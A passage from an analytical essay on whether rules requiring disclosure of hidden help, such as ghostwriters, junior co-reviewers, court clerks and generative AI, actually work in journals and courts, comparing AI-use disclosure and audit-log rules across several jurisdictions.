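The principles in the CCJE's Opinion No. 22, on judicial assistants, are compatible with both the Swiss practice and more secretive ones, and the opinion doesn't test which works better.

### Ghostwriters in medical journals

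Medical journals have tried for longer to expose hidden authors. Typically, a drug company pays a professional ghostwriter to prepare an article, which university doctors then publish under their own names. Journals responded with rules about who counts as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to have contributed substantially to both the research and the writing, and asks them to acknowledge anyone else who helped. Many journals also publish a statement of what each author did.

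*Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six leading journals in 2008, and compares the results with those of a similar survey about articles from 1996. The share of articles with a ghost author fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The share with an honorary author, meaning someone listed without having done enough to deserve it, barely changed, going from about 19% to 18%.

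Hidden writers became rarer, but honorary authors, who sign work without earning the credit, stayed about as common. The second result is discouraging for oversight chains, because an honorary author is much like a judge who signs an opinion without examining it. More disclosure about helpers didn't obviously make the signers do more work.

The fall in ghostwriting isn't clearly due to the journals' rules either. Lawsuits against drug companies exposed several ghostwriting programmes during those years, which probably deterred some authors. Others may have become less willing to admit to ghostwriting in a survey.

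Documents can reveal more than surveys. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), Gøtzsche and colleagues compared the original plans of 44 industry trials from the mid-1990s with the published articles. They found evidence of ghost authors, many of them statisticians, in 33 trials (75%). The share rose to 91% when they added trials where the article thanked somebody who should have been listed as an author. The surveys covered all kinds of articles, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the added trials show that an article can name a contributor without disclosing their role. A reader who sees a statistician thanked at the end of an article won't guess that this person did the analysis.

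Describing the work might solve this, but only if people describe it accurately. In *Reliability of disclosure forms of authors' contributions* (2007), Ilakovac and colleagues asked corresponding authors at a Croatian medical journal to state their own contributions on two occasions. More than two-thirds changed their answer on at least one item. They had little reason to lie about such details, so they were presumably unsure what counted as, say, "drafting". A judge describing a clerk's contribution would have the same trouble.

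### Junior scientists who review in someone else's name

Peer review also has hidden intermediaries. A senior scientist invited to review a manuscript may pass it to a student or junior researcher, who writes some or all of the report, and the journal's editor sees only the senior scientist's name. As in a judge's chambers, the person who answers for the work may not be the one who did the reading.

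McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 498 early-career researchers for *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts*. About three-quarters had helped with a review, and most considered this good training. About half had ghostwritten a review, meaning the editor didn't learn their name, although 81% thought this unethical. Respondents said this happened because supervisors and juniors hadn't discussed it, people believed that only articles have co-authors, and journals' practices discouraged naming co-reviewers.

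Journals can add a box to the review form asking whether anyone helped with the review. The box makes disclosure easy and shows that the journal accepts co-reviewing, so it should work on supervisors who had never thought to mention help. It will have less effect on supervisors who want the credit or have broken a rule against sharing the manuscript. An empty box can mean that nobody helped or that the reviewer didn't say so. To test compliance, a journal would have to compare its forms with what junior researchers report anonymously.

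A naming rule is easier to enforce for junior reviewers because many of them want to be named. A credited review helps their careers, so they have a reason to raise the matter themselves. By contrast, a law clerk is bound to silence, and an intern who has used a forbidden chatbot would prefer not to be asked about it.

### The case against disclosure

The need for frank advice is a good reason to keep a clerk's memo confidential, but it hardly applies to the clerk's name or a general description of the job. Swiss clerks sign judgments without revealing what they advised. The argument has some force against publishing a detailed account of a clerk's work on one case, since "the clerk rewrote the section on damages after the judges' first discussion" reveals something about the deliberations.

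Harassment is a more serious worry in courts. Judge Wingate's order concerned diversity programmes in Mississippi's schools, and strangers might well harass a clerk named in such a case. Judges have some security and are used to public criticism, while a clerk may be 26 and looking for their next job. Naming the clerk would also encourage people to blame them for the judge's decision. Courts could avoid most of this by disclosing the role and the task but not the person, for example by saying that a law clerk prepared the first draft. They would then lose the check on conflicts of interest, unless they gave the name to the parties alone. Arbitration is usually private, so naming people there is less risky.

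Finally, a losing party can exploit disclosure, because every fact disclosed about an assistant is a possible ground for a challenge. Challenges cost money even when they fail. CIS Arbitration Forum (2026), reviewing the LCIA's published decisions on challenges to arbitrators, reports that only 5.1% succeeded. It also found that respondents brought every challenge to a whole tribunal between 2017 and 2022. Delay usually favors respondents, so at least some of these challenges were probably tactical.

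But challenges to arbitrators are rare. The LCIA dealt with seven in 2021, fewer than one for every 40 new cases, according to Shoosmiths. In 2022 there were none, for the first time in 25 years, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *LCIA publishes its Casework Report for 2022*. Article 14A was in the LCIA's rules by then, so telling the parties about secretaries' tasks evidently didn't lead to a wave of challenges. These figures don't include objections to a secretary before the appointment, which are the easier way to cause trouble under Article 14A. Such an objection is also much easier to resolve than an attack on a finished award, because the tribunal can choose another secretary or do without one.

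## Do rules requiring disclosure of AI use work?

An arbitrator can comply with a rule to name the secretary without disclosing whether the secretary used a chatbot. Courts have therefore begun to write separate rules for AI. Some require staff to tell the judge when they use it, which is internal disclosure. Others cover what the judge tells the parties and the public, or require an audit log, a stored record that can be inspected later. The same four tests apply to these rules as to rules about human assistants: whether people comply, whether violations can be detected, whether the rules change conduct, and whether they make the practice more hidden. Most of the court rules are a year or two old, so the best evidence on compliance comes from scientific journals and offices.

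### Telling the judge

The clearest rule on internal disclosure comes from New South Wales. In *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges in Respect of Use of Generative AI* (Bell, 2024), the state's chief justice writes that judges "should require that their associates, tipstaves or researchers disclose" to them any use of generative AI for research or a related purpose. These staff must also verify the output themselves. Associates and tipstaves are a judge's personal staff, and many of them do much the same work as American law clerks.

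The guidelines let staff use AI for research, but not to edit or proofread a draft judgment. An associate who has asked a chatbot about late delivery can therefore tell the judge without admitting misconduct. The New Jersey intern could not do this, because Judge Neals's chambers banned AI. A tipstaff in Sydney who has pasted a draft judgment into a chatbot to fix the grammar would also have to admit misconduct.

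The duty also requires little detail. An associate could satisfy it by saying "I used ChatGPT this morning", although the judge would learn more from the question the associate typed. The guidelines tell judges to be "astute to identify any undisclosed use" by litigants and lawyers, and list warning signs, but don't give similar advice about staff. Six other courts and tribunals in the state had adopted the guidelines by March 2026, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This shows that courts accept the rule, but doesn't show whether associates obey it.

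The US federal courts ask for less. Their administrative office sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals withdrew the CorMedix opinion. The office has never published the text, but it described the contents in a letter to Senator Grassley (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2025). According to the letter, the guidance suggests that users think about "whether the use of AI should be disclosed", and to whom, so a clerk who considers this and decides to tell nobody has still followed the recommendation.

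The guidance also advises users to consider whether disclosure is compatible with confidentiality and with protecting the integrity of the judiciary. Those are reasons to be cautious about telling the parties, but they hardly apply to a clerk telling the judge. Because the guidance treats the two as one question, it gives staff reasons not to tell the judge, even though those reasons were never meant for conversations inside chambers.

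The administrative office calls the guidance temporary and may have wanted to leave room for courts with very different needs. But in October 2025 Grassley was already asking for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Eleven months later, nothing had replaced the guidance. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the 24-member task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and that more guidance might follow within a year.

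### Telling the parties

In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed that he had used AI in producing a decision, though no rule required him to. In the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), he had to decide which documents the tax authority, HMRC, must hand over in eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The last part of the decision begins, "I have used AI in the production of this decision."

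McNall said he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and had not used it for legal research. He acknowledged that judges don't generally have to describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so here. He said the case suited AI because both sides had made their arguments in writing and he didn't have to decide whether any witness was honest.

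This statement is useful because it names the task as well as the technology. The parties could also compare McNall's account of their arguments with what they had submitted, but they couldn't see the AI summaries. If a summary had left out an argument and McNall had then missed it, the decision would have looked as if he had found the argument too weak to mention.

McNall was also in the easiest position to disclose, because he had used the tool himself. English judges still have no general duty to disclose their use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* promises a "cautious but positive" approach and leaves the 2025 guidance for judges in place.

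Colombia expects more of officials who use AI. A judge there, hearing an appeal about an autistic child's medical care, questioned ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into the ruling. The Corte Constitucional (2024), the country's constitutional court, let the ruling stand because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. But it found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It held that, as a minimum, officials who use AI must not let it replace human reasoning and must meet duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy. That December, the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) set guidelines for the "respectful, responsible, safe and ethical use" of AI in the courts.

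The Colombian judge disclosed more than McNall did, but still not enough. A transcript shows what the judge asked and what the chatbot answered, but not what the judge did to check the answers. The ruling survived because the judge had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT, yet the transcript could have looked the same if the order had been reversed.

Government offices may resist admitting that they use AI. Thomas Elsbury made a freedom of information request about HMRC's use of language models to check claims for research tax relief. HMRC refused, and in November 2024 the Information Commissioner agreed that even confirming the use of AI might help people making fraudulent claims. A tribunal overturned that decision in August 2025, according to ACCA's *Landmark ruling goes against HMRC*. Pinsent Masons explains that HMRC then had to confirm whether it held the information and either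 supply it or give its grounds for refusing.

HMRC's argument has some merit when someone asks how a model picks out suspicious claims, since a fraudster could use the answer. It is much weaker when someone asks whether staff use a chatbot to write letters.

### Arbitrators and *LaPaglia v. Valve*

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) is closer to the London rules on tribunal secretaries. It encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using an AI tool and not to use it if the parties disagree about it. The arbitrator remains responsible for the award either way. The guideline is soft law, so it binds a tribunal only if someone adopts it for the case.

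A party who suspects that an arbitrator used AI without asking has very little evidence to rely on. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in a federal court in California in April 2025, a buyer of computer games asked the court to throw out an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. His petition relied partly on the arbitrator's story about using ChatGPT to write a short article, and on how quickly the arbitrator issued the award before leaving on a trip. His lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage from the award looked machine-written, and the reply was that it did.

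None of this is good evidence. Many people have tried ChatGPT, arbitrators worked quickly ahead of holidays long before it existed, and a chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is very weak evidence. Russia had better evidence in the Yukos case, an assistant's billing records and the opinions of two linguists, but it still lost on this point.

### Keeping a record

Brazil has separate rules for disclosing AI use in a decision and for recording it internally, two questions that the American guidance combines. Under the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, judges who use generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it there. But the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

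The parties therefore need not be told about AI use, although it must be recorded. In *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*, the lawyer Menna Barreto (2026) concludes that judges do not have to disclose AI use in a ruling. Courts must tell outside users when AI is part of a service they receive, but a separate clause lets whoever signs a decision choose whether to mention AI in its text.

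An automatic record doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, provided people use the court's own tool. But if a court offers no AI system tailored to judicial work, judges and staff may take out private subscriptions, and the resolution then relies on reporting. A judge with such a subscription must give the court information about its use, and so must a manager whose team includes someone with one. This gives managers a reason to ask their staff about AI, but they have nothing to report if an assistant doesn't tell them.

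The resolution gives the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports. The reports could show that a court relies heavily on AI, but a losing party would want to see the entry for its own case.

The Indian state of Kerala adopted a policy on AI use in its district courts in July 2025. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, courts "shall maintain a detailed audit of all instances wherein AI tools are used". The records must include the tool and the "human verification process adopted". Brazil's clause on drafting doesn't require a record of how anyone checked the output, so Kerala's records could be more informative.

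Kerala's policy covers interns, law clerks and personal devices, according to LiveLaw's *Responsible Integration Of Artificial Intelligence In Kerala's District Judiciary*, so it would have covered the New Jersey intern. It doesn't cover the High Court that issued it, as SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) points out.

But the policy also bans ChatGPT and other unapproved cloud services, and forbids using any AI tool to reach findings or judgments. Dhanam's *No AI in judgments* reports that breaches may lead to disciplinary action. Unless the software makes the entries automatically, an intern who used ChatGPT would have to record evidence of their own breach. The record will therefore probably be most complete where it matters least, for approved tools used properly.

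### Privacy rules can empty the record

Neither rule expressly requires the court to keep the operator's prompts and the tool's answers. In the late-delivery example, a bare entry would show that the intern had used a chatbot on the case, but not that the intern had asked only for cases that excuse late delivery.

Some rules encourage people to delete this information. Brazil's resolution requires the AI systems that courts buy to include an option to delete the prompt history or not store it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges and their staff to disable chat history in public chatbots where possible, so that conversations are permanently deleted after 30 days. Both rules have the good purpose of keeping confidential information away from technology companies. But a court that deletes the company's copy without keeping its own loses the best evidence of what happened.

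A California law, SB 524, has required since January 2026 that police reports written wholly or partly with AI say so, and that the officer sign to confirm having reviewed the report. The police department must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the makers of Draft One, a widely used AI tool for writing police reports, had designed it not to save the first draft.

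The label matters because experienced supervisors couldn't tell AI-assisted reports from others in a test by Adams and colleagues. The saved draft is even more useful because a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report to see whether the officer corrected the account or only signed it. Nobody outside the tribunal could make that comparison in the Yukos case. A year of saved drafts and final reports would also let researchers measure how much officers edit, and whether they edit less as they get used to the tool.

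The rules differ a good deal in what they would reveal about the intern's chatbot in the late-delivery example.

| Rule | Would the judge learn of it? | Would the parties? | Would a record remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interim guidance | If the intern chooses to say so | Left open | Not mentioned in the published description |
| New South Wales | Yes, if the intern obeys | No duty to tell them | No duty to keep one |
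| England and Wales | If the judge asks | Not generally | Staff should turn chat history off |
| Colombia | The judge has to find out | Yes, if the judge knows | In the ruling itself |
| Brazil | If the judge asks or checks the record | At the judge's discretion | Yes on the court's system, doubtful on a private account |
| Kerala | If someone records it | No duty in the published list | Yes, if the intern admits a breach |

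### How many people disclose?

Scientific journals have had disclosure rules for AI since 2023, and compliance is poor. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, looked at 5,114 journals and found that 70% had a policy on AI, most often one requiring disclosure. They then searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 papers, or 0.1%, disclosed any use of AI.

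Some authors hadn't used AI, and others may have disclosed it on a form that readers never see. But even if only one paper in ten had involved AI, the 76 disclosures would cover only about 1% of those papers. He and Bu also found that AI writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. This is evidence against the idea that disclosure rules reduce AI use, but it is weak evidence about what disclosure itself would do, because almost nobody follows the rules.

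The American Association for Cancer Research could check its authors more directly, because it asks them about AI use when they submit a manuscript. It ran a detector on its submissions and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. According to a 2025 news report in *Nature*, fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use, although the publisher required it. Detectors make mistakes, and some authors may not have thought that polishing their English counted, but most of those who should have disclosed AI use apparently didn't.

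The cancer researchers disclosed AI use far more often than the authors in He and Bu's sample. The two figures measure different things, so the gap may not mean much, but a direct question on a form is harder to overlook than a paragraph in a journal's instructions. If that explains part of the gap, a judge would learn more by asking "Did you use AI for this, and what did you ask it?" about every memo than by relying on a written policy.

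Many employees also hide their use of AI at work. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they had done so, for instance by presenting its output as their own work. Slack's *Workforce Index* from autumn 2024 found that 48% of desk workers would be uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks.

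These surveys covered very different jobs and rules, and many of the employees may have had no duty to tell anyone. The 57% also includes anyone who had ever hidden their use. The surveys are still the closest evidence about internal disclosure, because an employee's relationship with a manager is much like a clerk's with a judge. A clerk probably has more to lose, since a judge's recommendation can shape the clerk's career.

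### Why people keep quiet

People who disclose that they used AI tend to be trusted less than those who say nothing. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found this in all 13 of their experiments, covering roles including professors, analysts and managers. Students' trust in a professor, for example, fell by about 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Rewording the disclosure didn't remove the loss, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

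People were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their AI use, which would be a good reason to disclose it if exposure were likely. Suppose a clerk loses 16 points of trust on some scale by telling the judge, and 30 by being found out. A clerk who cares only about trust should then disclose if the chance of being found out is above 53% (16/30). The actual chance is probably far lower when the AI's work is a half-page note that the clerk has rewritten.

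Audits help, but only partly. If a court compared one memo in ten with its AI log, a clerk who stayed silent would lose 3 points on average, still far less than the 16 lost by disclosing. Making disclosure less damaging may be easier. If everyone in chambers reported their AI use on every memo and the judge treated it as routine, a clerk might lose only 2 points by disclosing, and the same audits would be enough. This is an argument for the New South Wales approach of permitting research with AI and requiring staff to report it. These numbers are invented, though, and nobody has shown that routine reporting would reduce the loss that much.

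Some evidence suggests that the penalty for disclosing AI use can fall. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and that observers did judge AI users this way. But the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task, and managers who often used AI themselves didn't hold it against job applicants. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology, though it didn't disappear. Most of the federal judges who answered the December 2025 survey had used AI at least once, so their clerks may overestimate the penalty for disclosing their own use.

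The public may also forgive judges for using AI more readily than students forgive professors. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues generally thought an algorithm's decisions were as fair as a person's if a human had reviewed them, even minimally. A judge who discloses that AI summarised the documents, and that he checked the summaries, might therefore lose little trust. However, the participants were comparing ways of making a decision, not reading a ruling that ended with a note like McNall's, and a losing party would read such a note with more hostility than a survey participant.

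For judges, unlike clerks, a small loss of trust isn't a sufficient reason to keep AI use private. If knowing how a judge prepared a ruling would make people trust it less, they arguably have a right to know. The better argument against disclosure is that the public may react to the word "AI" rather than to anything that affected the case. Requiring judges to say what they used AI for partly addresses this, because "AI summarised the parties' submissions" gives readers something more specific to assess.

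### Can disclosure make people careless?

Disclosure could also backfire if the person who discloses feels less obliged to get things right. In the classic experiment on financial advice, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other participants guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested $20.16 on average when the other person didn't know about this conflict of interest, and $24.16 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions.

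A clerk who writes "AI-assisted" at the top of a memo might similarly feel that the judge has been warned. The comparison is loose, because the clerk, unlike the advisers, doesn't gain from misleading anyone. Disclosure can also improve behaviour. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A clerk who has to report every use of a chatbot might not use one for a question that ten minutes in a law library would answer.

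The experiment with teachers and AI-labelled marks suggests that readers can become careless too, although other experiments found no effect from such labels. The New South Wales guidelines offer some protection because they require staff to verify the output as well as disclose it, and tell judges to scrutinise it too. Without those duties, each reader might assume that the label was meant as a warning to someone else.

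### How the three kinds of rule compare

Outward disclosure is the most studied kind of disclosure and, on the evidence, the least effective. Few authors comply, and when a paper has no disclosure statement, readers can't tell whether it needed one. AI writing has grown in journals with disclosure rules, which suggests the rules have little effect on conduct. Disclosing AI use also lowers trust, which gives people a reason to hide it. Judges may behave better than authors, since they sign far fewer documents in public and have more to lose from exposure. But a judge can't disclose AI use that a clerk hasn't mentioned, so even an honest judge may fail to comply.

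The case for internal disclosure rests mainly on its design. The information stays in chambers, so deliberations remain secret, and it reaches the judge before the order goes out, when there is still time to look for the sixth case. A suspicious judge can also ask the clerk in person. But the surveys of office workers suggest that many clerks would say nothing unless the judge asked directly, and a judge probably can't detect a false answer by reading the memo. An anonymous survey could establish fairly cheaply whether clerks in New South Wales disclose more than clerks elsewhere.

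Automatic logs should do best on compliance and detection, because staff can't forget to make an entry and an auditor can compare the entries with what people reported. The likely weakness is concealment, because a clerk who dislikes the log can use a chatbot on a phone. A court could then see fewer entries each month and conclude that staff were using AI less, when they had only moved to a tool that wasn't logged.

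Brazil is well placed to find out how often this happens. The resolution requires courts to pass information about private subscriptions to a national committee, which must report every year on the use of AI in the judiciary. If the committee also surveyed staff anonymously, it could compare their answers with the logs. Suppose 40% of a court's staff said they used AI for drafting every week, but the log showed weekly use by only 15%. At least 25% of the staff would be using AI outside the court's system, and the court would know that its official tool was too limited, too slow or too closely watched for them.
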